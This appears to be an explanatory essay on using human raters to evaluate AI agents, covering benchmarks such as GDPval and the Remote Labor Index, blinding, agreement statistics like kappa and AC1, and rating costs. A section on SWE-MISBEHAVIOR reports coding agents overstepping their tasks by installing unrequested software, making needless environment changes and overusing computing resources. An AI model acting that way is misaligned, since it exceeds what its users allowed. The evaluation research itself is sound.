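The last step can change the success rate considerably. Suppose both raters pass 105 of the 200 replies, both fail 65, and an adjudicator passes half of the 30 they dispute. The final success rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Anyone with the original labels can see that a stricter or more lenient adjudicator could have put it anywhere from 52.5% to 67.5%.

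### Two benchmarks with a professional's work as the standard

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. The tasks call for documents, slides, spreadsheets and design files. Other experts in the same occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, each model made three attempts, and three experts graded each attempt against the professional's version. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI had an interest in the result, so it is reassuring that a competitor's model came first.

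*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation and game development. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers examples of their past work. Trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. This standard discourages evaluators from applying their personal taste.

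The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They replaced the rubrics with a single three-point scale: worse than the freelancer's work and unacceptable, as good and acceptable, or better.

This loses some of the protection of a written rubric, so the evaluators' training had to make up for it. The researchers used videos and documents to instruct evaluators, for example, not to penalize the agent for minor flaws that the freelancer's work also had. They revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Agreement was 94.4% with the final instructions.

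When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The two figures for Fable 5 differ by less than one project.

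More recent scores on GDPval are harder to interpret. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, on which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a score of 1890. That score is a relative rating, like a chess player's, so it doesn't measure how often experts would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

Expert raters also can't make up for what a task leaves out. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with a client, and work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as search-engine optimisation.

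### How well the benchmarks hid authorship

OpenAI removed model names from the files in GDPval but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who disliked AI could therefore have guessed which work to mark down. Rewriting everything in a uniform style would have removed these clues, but the experts would then have graded work the models had not produced. A simpler precaution is to ask raters afterwards which work they think came from a model, and check whether their guesses predict their preferences.

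The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the agent's. Their training listed typical AI faults to look for, such as unreadable text in images. This probably helped them find real faults quickly, but it also encouraged them to examine the agent's work more suspiciously than the freelancer's. Comparing two unlabelled pieces of work, as in GDPval, would have been fairer, but the evaluators would not have known which one a client had accepted.

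### Agreement between raters, and with an automated grader

GDPval's experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time on whether the model's work or the professional's was better. If one expert had a preference and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement.

Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable here because the scores are ordered, although both have versions for ordered scores. A rough correction for chance is still easy. If a model wins half of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts' 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

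Carelessness probably doesn't explain so much disagreement, because the average comparison took more than an hour. The experts considered style and layout as well as accuracy, and two competent people can weigh these differently. OpenAI also had other experts re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of these new ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A benchmark with one rater per task would have recorded all of those as losses.

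OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. The paper describes this as only 5% below the agreement between experts, which was 70.8%. But chance agreement is 50%, so the grader's margin over chance is 15.7 points, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8. Both agreement rates exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably, such as those that require internet access.

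According to the paper's appendix, the grader agreed with the experts less on the work of capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the experts' rate of agreement with one another on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, which is plausible, but the appendix reports only how much the grader disagreed with the experts, not whether it was too harsh or too generous. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

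The Remote Labor Index had three evaluators judge each piece of work independently and used the majority decision. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable, but nearly all of the work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Evaluators also compared two agents' work and chose the first, the second or a tie. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons. If the three options were equally common, random choices would agree 33% of the time and kappa would be about 0.36. Evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of their disagreements were between a preference and a tie.

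The two figures differ so much mainly because the questions were different. The failures evaluators found included corrupted files, eight-second videos where the client had asked for eight minutes, and drawings made of basic shapes. Almost anyone would reject these, but it is much harder to say which of two unacceptable videos is closer to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents improve, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

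The researchers then checked every piece of work that the evaluators had accepted, and two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons for wrongly rejected work. They found none, which puts the rate of wrongful rejection below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But if evaluators had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the best agent's failures, its true success rate would have been about 8%, not 2.5%. Checking all the acceptances but only a sample of the rejections also tends to lower the reported rate, because the researchers could correct every mistake in the agent's favour but only a few of the mistakes against it.

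### Authors who grade attempts at their own questions

For some work, the best-qualified raters are also the most attached to a particular answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents couldn't look up the findings because neither paper was public.

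Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of credit for its own use and more for experiments. It did the engineering without help, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1.

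These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and their objections draw on that experience. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Someone new to the problem might not have known how many other signals the agent could have tried.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that submitting the agents' papers to a conference, where reviewers wouldn't know that an AI had written them, would be a weak test. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would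 agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual agreement of 75% gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.33.

A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance that at least one is accepted.

But the authors' grades break several rules of the protocol. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the agent's. They are also co-authors of the study that reports their grades. Stephan Rabanser belongs to both the core team that ran the experiment and the group that wrote the original paper on tables. The study acknowledges that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Each paper received only one set of scores, so nobody can calculate how closely two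 experts would agree.

Several facts suggest that bias did not decide the outcome. The reviewers praised the agents' literature reviews and said that their first ideas resembled the authors' own. The paper on personas scored three out of four for originality. Both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review. A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Only a large bias could have changed the result for papers this weak, but a small one could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted.

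The experts also made clear which faults were fatal, which the AI reviewers did not. The AI reviews mentioned the most serious faults, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out, however, that both papers were bad, so their experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

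A stronger design would use expert raters who are less attached to the work. Researchers who work on the same topic, but wrote neither paper, could grade the agent's attempt alongside a human one without knowing which was which. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter in which two of the study's authors summarise it, expresses interest in the related remedy of putting "adversarial collaborators" on the core team.

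### Grading before seeing the automated score

People who check a model judge can be swayed by its verdict, as happened when the labelling form for product recommendations displayed the judge's answer. Staged unblinding prevents this by showing raters the automated results only after they have committed to their own ratings.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used it to check their benchmark of 615 questions from business-school cases. They had a model turn each instructor's solution into a checklist, and another model score answers against it. Three annotators with experience of grading business cases then went through seven stages:

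1. Read the question and the instructor's solution, and decide whether both are usable.
2. Write a rubric, before seeing the answer to be graded.
3. Read the answer and grade it with that rubric.
4. See the automated rubric and say whether it is acceptable.
5. See the automated score and say whether it is acceptable.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores.

All three annotators graded the same ten answers. They agreed that every question and every instructor's solution was usable, but their grades differed widely. Pairs of annotators scored the same answer within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and one answer received scores from 0% to 100%. Annotators' scores were within ten points of the automated score 40% of the time.

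Patel and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that the automated scores agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another. Ten answers and three annotators give 30 pairs of human scores and 30 pairs of one human and one automated score, so the percentages represent 14 and 12 pairs.

After seeing the automated results, the annotators rated every rubric and 96% of the scores as acceptable or mainly acceptable. If the study had started at that point, the annotators would have seemed to agree almost completely, even though their own scores were often more than ten points apart. The judge didn't necessarily influence them, since an annotator can find a score acceptable and still prefer a different one. But only the earlier stages could show how far apart the annotators were, or that the judge was on average 6.4 points more lenient than they were.

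Having each annotator write their own rubric also exposes disagreements that a shared rubric would hide. Three people who apply the same checklist may give identical scores even if two of them think it leaves out the main point. However, the annotators' rubrics weren't fully independent of the automated one, because all were based on the same instructor's solution.

### Objections to human raters

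Human raters are inconsistent, and the protocol handles this weakness better than any other. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. As with panels of models, the benefit shrinks if the raters make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same training video.

Human raters also get tired. Comparing their separate ratings will reveal some of the resulting mistakes, but not if every rater sees the items in the same order and reaches the difficult ones at the end of the day. Giving each rater a different random order solves that, and repeating a few items shows whether a rater's standards have drifted. Mazeika and colleagues instead limited the work, asking evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each acceptance decision and to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. This is sensible when a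 third of the agents' work is incomplete, but evaluators will miss more flaws as the flaws become subtler.

Raters who don't know who produced a piece of work can still be swayed by its polish. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy, and the experts preferred Claude's work overall. When OpenAI added instructions telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting thoroughly, the experts' preference for it rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain was surely deserved, because the instructions also told it to check for correctness, and black squares, which any client would mind, had previously appeared in more than half of its PDF files. But raters may also favor a well-presented report with wrong figures. A rubric can reduce that risk by scoring accuracy separately from presentation and making a serious factual error an automatic failure.

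The raters are often the study's own authors, who know what result they want. Members of the research group labelled the chatbot replies in *EUDAIMONIA*. In the study of coding agents' work reports, the second researcher started from the first one's labels, which is a weaker check than rating separately. Recruiting outsiders removes the conflict of interest. Where only the authors have the expertise, they can rate separately and publish their original labels. Outsiders can also re-rate a sample.

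The protocol does least to prevent raters from using AI themselves. A rater paid by the item could paste each one into a chatbot and submit its verdict with a convincing written justification. The evaluator would then mistake a model's judgment for a person's, and might use it to test another model judge. Supervised sessions would make this harder, as would including a few items with faults that current chatbots are known to miss. Having two raters work separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because their agreement would probably go up if both consulted the same chatbot.

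## What high or low agreement does and does not prove

The agreement figure that researchers usually publish with their ratings depends on the runs as well as on the raters, so a high figure is not enough reason to trust the ratings. In *High Agreement but Low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described how two raters can agree on nearly every item and still have a kappa close to zero.

Suppose two raters score 100 runs by a mediocre agent and 100 runs by a strong one, and they agree on 90 runs in each set.

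| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre agent | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Strong agent | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Kappa drops because each rater passes 93% of the strong agent's runs. Raters with those pass rates would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, of runs by chance, so their 90% agreement is only slightly better than chance. When one label is much more common than the other, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero, which is known as the prevalence problem.

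The low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which runs failed. Each rater failed seven of the strong agent's runs, but only two of those runs were the same. A developer investigating the failures would study mostly different runs depending on which rater they relied on.

### Rare labels in studies of agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in scientific agents' trajectories, such as forming a hypothesis or running a test, and the links between those steps. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 trajectories. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of their verdicts, but kappa was only 0.067.

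The researchers correctly attribute the low kappa to the experts finding almost every label correct, but their percentages also imply that two of the experts had no rejections in common. Of some 540 step labels, one expert rejected about 39 and the other about 4. They disagreed on 43, which is the sum of the two, so they can't have rejected any of the same labels. The links show the same pattern, with 56 rejections by one expert, 1 by the other, and 57 disagreements.

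Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, studied coding agents that overstep their task, for example by installing software nobody asked for. Three people labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three model judges. The table shows results for two of the judges.

| Judge | Misbehaviour | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
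| Gemini 3 Flash | Reading too few or too many files | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Needless changes to the software environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Excessive use of computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reading too few or too many files | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Needless changes to the software environment | 98.0% | −0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to the prevalence problem. But the underlying counts, which can be worked out from the figures for all three judges, look worse for Gemini than that explanation suggests. The human raters found needless changes to the environment in one of the 200 runs. Gemini missed that run and flagged 14 others. For excessive use of resources, the human raters flagged two or three runs and Gemini flagged about ten different ones.

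Either all of these flags were false alarms or the human raters missed many violations. Either way, the 92.5% agreement gives no reason to trust the judge when it reports a violation. Yet the benchmark relies on this judge for its finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of the runs that required it to execute or test code.

Kappa can be high even when one label is rare. Gemini's results for reading files imply that the less common label applied to roughly 14% of runs, but its kappa was still 0.85 because it gave that label to mostly the same runs as the human raters did. Claude's 85% agreement on the same question is about what a judge would get by giving every run the common label.

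The same problem affects the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues report final success rates of 0.8% to 2.5% for their agents, but not how often each evaluator accepted work, so we can only calculate kappa from assumed rates. If each evaluator accepted 5% of the work, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be about 0.41. If each accepted 2.8%, kappa would be about −0.03, and no two evaluators would have accepted the same piece of work. The rate can't be lower than 2.8%, because the evaluators disagreed on 5.6% of the work, and two evaluators can disagree on at most twice the share that each accepts.

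The final success rates narrow the range of possible kappa values. Work counted as successful only if at least two of three evaluators accepted it, and the average success rate across the six agents was 1.75%. If the 94.4% agreement covers the same work, with three ratings of each piece and no acceptances overturned later, kappa is between about 0.14 and 0.36.

The benchmark's main finding, that the agents of 2025 failed at nearly everything, still holds because any of these acceptance rates would support it. But the best agent, Manus, beat Grok 4 by only one project (2.5% against 2.1%), and that lead is too small to establish that Manus was better when evaluators often disagree about which work is acceptable. The same agreement rate would mean much more for a stronger agent. If evaluators accepted 15.8% of an agent's work, as they later did for Claude Fable 5, and still agreed 94.4% of the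 time, kappa would be about 0.79.

### PABAK, AC1 and their critics

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is an alternative to kappa for unbalanced labels. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 0.5, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, which is 0.80 for both agents in the example. Ríos-García and colleagues report an average PABAK of 0.853 alongside their kappa of 0.067. PABAK is the same statistic as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, and with two labels it adds no information to the observed agreement.

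Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different statistic, AC1. Gwet's argument is that raters who know the right label for most items aren't agreeing by chance on those items. AC1 assumes that raters are certain about some items and in effect toss a coin for the others. If at least one of two raters tosses a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels, on the reasoning that an even split suggests a lot of guessing. If *p* is the average pass rate, the estimated share of items with a coin toss is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and chance agreement is half of that:

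chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the strong agent, this is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

The best argument for these alternatives is that kappa can change when the raters' skill does not. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of successes and 95% of failures correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of runs however often the agent succeeds. But kappa is 0.81 if half the runs are failures and only 0.25 if 2% are, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases.

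Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same pass rate *p* will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given level of observed agreement, it rises as the labels become more unbalanced, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each pass 90% of items and never fail the same item. That is the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

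The next table compares the two agents' statistics with those of two raters who each fail a random 5% of runs without looking at them.

| | Mediocre agent | Strong agent | Random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on failures | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

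PABAK and AC1 are both slightly higher for the random raters than for the people who rated the strong agent, so a high value of either does not show that raters can recognise a rare failure. Vach and Gerke also warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, found that AC1 stayed close to the percentage of agreement when a diagnosis was rare. For one personality disorder, a pair of raters had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Those values fit a group of ten patients in which one rater diagnosed one person and the other diagnosed nobody. Agreement about the other nine patients is no evidence that the raters could recognise the disorder.

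Much of this dispute is about what kappa should measure. When failures are rare, kappa is a poor measure of the raters' general skill, as the example of the 95% accurate raters shows, but it is a fair description of the labels they produce. If only 2% of runs are failures, just 28% of the runs that one of those raters marks as failures will be real ones, because false alarms outnumber real failures. A low kappa on unbalanced data therefore means that the raters have not shown on these runs that they can find the rare label, but it doesn't prove that they are careless.

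### What to report

A single number isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the full table of joint passes, joint failures and both kinds of disagreement is. The table has only four numbers, and a reader can calculate any of the statistics from them.

Agreement on each label is the most useful summary of that table. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend it for medical diagnoses under the name "specific agreement":

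agreement on a label = 2 × joint uses / (2 × joint uses + disagreements)

For the strong agent, the two raters' agreement is 95% (176/186) on passes and 29% (4/14) on failures. If one of them, picked at random, fails a run, there is a 29% chance the other failed it too.

de Vet and colleagues compare kappa to judging a set of scales by the people who stand on them. An error of half a kilogram matters little when weighing adults and a lot when weighing newborn babies. They think a doctor with one patient needs to know how likely a colleague is to give the same diagnosis, which kappa doesn't reveal. But they accept kappa-like measures for deciding whether a test can tell patients apart in a given population. An evaluator who is testing a rubric has the second kind of question, so it makes sense to report kappa as well.

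Agreement can't be measured precisely from only a few failures. Using Fleiss and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is 0.68 to 0.92 for the mediocre agent and −0.09 to 0.56 for the strong one. Rater B failed two of the seven runs that rater A failed, and the 95% interval for that share is about 4% to 71%. With so few failures, the raters could be nearly useless at spotting them or fairly good at it.

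The solution is to rate more failures. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, recommends balancing the labels when planning an agreement study. An evaluator can do this by adding runs that failed a programmed test, as long as the raters don't know which ones they are. The same raters will have a lower kappa on ordinary runs than on this balanced sample if failures are rare in ordinary runs, so the evaluator should publish the sampling method and the usual failure rate.

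### Agreement between scorers who are wrong

Agreement between two raters sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but even a kappa of 1 on a balanced sample doesn't show that their labels are correct. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 pass-or-fail verdicts and every run has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong about each of the other 10 runs, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 95%. It could be as low as 5%, because they could both be wrong about all 90 runs on which they agree.

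Kaddour and colleagues, who measured agents' overconfidence on software tasks, give an extreme example of models agreeing but being wrong. Before starting work, their three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Each model was predicting the result of its own attempt. If a shared prediction counted as correct only when it came true for all three, that would partly explain the low figure.

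When the models had to look for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were correct. This was less agreement but more accuracy than in the first set of predictions. The instruction to look for bugs may not be the only reason, because the models also made the second set at a later stage.

Kappa would probably have revealed the problem in the first set. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, and a model that always predicts success has a kappa of 0 with any other model. But kappa can't detect mistakes that raters share on the same runs.

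### Whether matching human agreement is enough to replace a person

Many papers argue that a model judge is as good as another person if it agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. This argument has some merit, because human agreement is a more realistic target than 100%. If two experts agree on 80% of runs, nobody should reject a judge for agreeing with each of them on only 80%.

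Ríos-García and colleagues used a model to label their agents' trajectories. Experts accepted 95.7% of its labels but agreed with one another only 92.6% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that the model performs "within the range of human expert judgment". But the experts were reviewing the model's labels, and if two experts reject different labels, each will always agree with the model more than with the other. Suppose the model gets 10% of labels wrong, and each of two experts catches a different half of those errors and accepts every other label. Each expert then agrees with the model on 95% of labels but with the other expert on only 90%, because each missed the errors the other caught.

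High raw agreement can also mislead when one label is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its runs, and two people each judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, making their errors independently. They will agree on 82% of runs. A judge that passes every run will agree with each of them on 86%, which is above "human level", although it never finds a failure. Its kappa with each person would be 0, compared with 0.25 between the two people, so kappa is the better guide here.

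Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a more careful comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three people to label the same items. The evaluator sets one person aside and finds the share of items on which the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 if the people are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The evaluator repeats this for every person, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

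This improves on comparing two averages because it accounts for chance and prevents one poor rater from setting the standard for everyone. But it still treats the other people's labels as correct. With three of the 90% accurate raters above, the judge that passes everything would do at least as well as the person on 96% of runs, and the person would do at least as well as the judge on 92%. Given enough runs, the judge would pass the simple version of the test without any margin. An evaluator who cares about failures should run the test on them separately or give them more weight.

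Even when a judge rightly passes an agreement test, the result only justifies using it in place of one rater among several, on similar work. A majority vote of three people cancels out many of their separate errors, but three runs of one judge may all contain the same mistakes. Replacing the whole panel with the judge would also remove the only way to discover those mistakes.

### When disagreement is information

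So far, every disagreement has counted as somebody's error. That is right when the question is whether a refund went through, but it may not be when the question is whether an apology was generous enough. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) uses crowd workers' labels of medical sentences to argue that disagreement often comes from an ambiguous sentence or overlapping categories rather than a careless worker. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers should treat such differences as part of the data and publish every rater's labels instead of merging them into one label.

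Raters can disagree because they apply different reasonable standards, which is a serious objection to judging a rating project by its kappa. Suppose an online shop's agent offers a voucher to a customer whose parcel arrived late. One experienced manager approves because the customer will probably come back, and another objects because the shop was not at fault. Both have understood the reply and applied a reasonable standard. If they have to agree on a single label, kappa will rise, but the shop will no longer know that some of its managers would object. METR's maintainers, who turned down about a third of the human changes they reviewed, may also have had stricter standards than the colleagues who had accepted those changes.

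But a team could use the same argument to excuse any badly written rubric. If its kappa is 0.3, it can always say that its raters have different perspectives. There are several ways to check whether the rubric is at fault.

Careless raters contradict themselves when they rate the same replies again, whereas a real difference in standards should survive the second round.

Having raters write down their reasons before they talk to each other helps identify a vague rubric. If one manager writes that a voucher isn't a "remedy" and another assumes it is, the rubric doesn't define the word clearly enough. If both accept that it is a remedy but disagree about whether the shop should have offered it, their disagreement isn't about the definition.

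The evaluator can then rewrite the rubric and give new replies to new raters. Better agreement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the old wording was at fault, because a rule can also hide a real difference of opinion. If the new rubric states that every late parcel deserves a voucher, the managers will agree on whether the agent followed the rule, even if half of them think the rule is foolish. It therefore helps to ask them both "Does this reply follow the policy?" and "Would you have sent it?" If agreement improves on the first question but not the second, the managers have different standards.

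Where such differences remain, a majority vote can hide them. Suppose five managers rate two agents, and a majority approves 70% of each agent's replies. The managers are unanimous about every reply from the first agent but split three to two on every reply from the second. A manager chosen at random would approve 70% of the first agent's replies but, on average, only 54% of the second's (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4).

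## What independent ratings cost and how to use a small number of them

Having five managers rate every reply shows where their standards differ, but it costs five times as much as having one. Most teams can afford human ratings for only some of their agent's runs, so they have to decide how many ratings they need and how to score the other runs.

### Hours and pay

Grading one model on OpenAI's GDPval takes about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person, because each of the 220 tasks requires nine comparisons and each comparison takes over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense of this grading among the benchmark's limitations and give it as their reason for releasing an automated grader.

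Grading was much quicker for the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to make an acceptance decision, with a 20-minute limit, and 17.4 minutes to compare two agents' work, with a 30-minute limit. With three evaluators for each of 240 projects, the acceptance decisions take about 137 hours per agent, though better work will probably take longer to judge.

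Reading trajectories can take far longer. The researchers who gave agents two unpublished research questions spent over a hundred hours on the logs of the two runs, according to AI as Normal Technology. They wanted to explain the failures, which takes more time than reaching a verdict. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of evaluation plans and code, using the tested agent's source code and traces of its runs. Each expert averaged 68 minutes per case, so the 40 cases took the three of them 136 hours.

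METR paid its software maintainers by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers judged their reviews to be high quality. It recorded how long each review took but did not publish the times. To save time, it had the maintainers review only half of the human-written changes.

Hourly pay varies more than tenfold. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, states an average rate of $86, and Fortune (2026) found listings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Two of Mercor's job listings show what specific tasks pay. *Healthcare operations Evaluator* offers $80 to $120 an hour for grading documents, spreadsheets and slides made by AI, and *Business Domain Expert* offers $60 to $80 for doing one task and then ranking five models' attempts at it. Customers pay more than these rates. The market-research firm Sacra puts payments to contractors at 60–70% of Mercor's revenue,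 so an expert paid $86 an hour would cost the customer $123 to $143.

Academic projects often pay much less. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, paid doctoral students with teaching experience $15 an hour and crowd workers with science degrees $10. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two legal experts in China, both with master's degrees in law, $15 an hour. The total can still be high when the work takes many hours. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) paid 15 experts about $10 an hour to annotate images and spent about $15,000, which implies about 1,500 hours of work.

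Cheap ratings may also be hasty. In *Pander Score* (2026), crowd workers graded chatbot replies in items that take about 82 seconds to read at a normal speed. The median worker spent 49 seconds, despite attention checks and a timer that enforced a minimum reading time.

### The costs around the ratings

Someone has to find and train the raters before they can rate any runs. OpenAI's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The experts who averaged 68 minutes per case each had two hours of training, including five practice cases, then a calibration round to align their standards.

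Pilot rounds and adjudication add to the raters' work. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two raters each scored 36 pilot items and 528 main items, then settled 100 of the main items together. If settling an item took each rater as long as scoring it, the pilot and adjudication added about 26% to the work of the main round. The raters were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own institution, which kept the cost down but made them less independent.

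The largest hidden cost is repeated rating, because every new agent produces new runs to rate. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, budgets 576 hours of human rating for twelve models, or 48 hours for each. It assumes 25 judgements an hour, a pace that suits short answers. The plan also describes how to cut the total to about 360 hours by repeating some questions less often, checking a smaller sample of the automatic scores and testing ten models instead of twelve.

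### A budget for 1,000 runs

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs by one agent, and a person needs 30 minutes to rate each.

| Design | Hours | Pay at $15 an hour | Pay at $86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person rates every run | 500 | $7,500 | $43,000 |
| Two people rate every run | 1,000 | $15,000 | $86,000 |
| Two people rate a random 100 runs | 100 | $1,500 | $8,600 |

In Kaddour and colleagues' study of overconfidence, the models that reviewed software patches cost $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. At those prices, a model judge could score all 1,000 runs for $230 to $520. A judge that reads long trajectories or opens finished files may cost several times as much, but would still be far cheaper than experts.

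The table leaves out the work around the ratings. For the smallest design, training each rater for two hours, piloting the ratings on ten runs and having a third person judge ten disputed runs would raise the total from 100 hours to 119.

The 30-minute assumption matters more than any other. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of short social scenarios, students rated 60 scenarios in about an hour. At that speed, one person could rate 1,000 items in about 17 hours, and there would be little reason to limit the number of ratings.

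### How many runs a kappa needs

Calculating kappa requires runs that two people have both rated, and these are the most expensive. The table shows the margin of a 95% confidence interval for kappa when two raters agree on 90% of runs, calculated with Cohen's formula for the standard error.

| Doubly rated runs | Half of the runs pass (kappa 0.80) | 93% of the runs pass (kappa 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
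| 30 | ±0.21 | ±0.82 |
| 100 | ±0.12 | ±0.45 |
| 400 | ±0.06 | ±0.23 |

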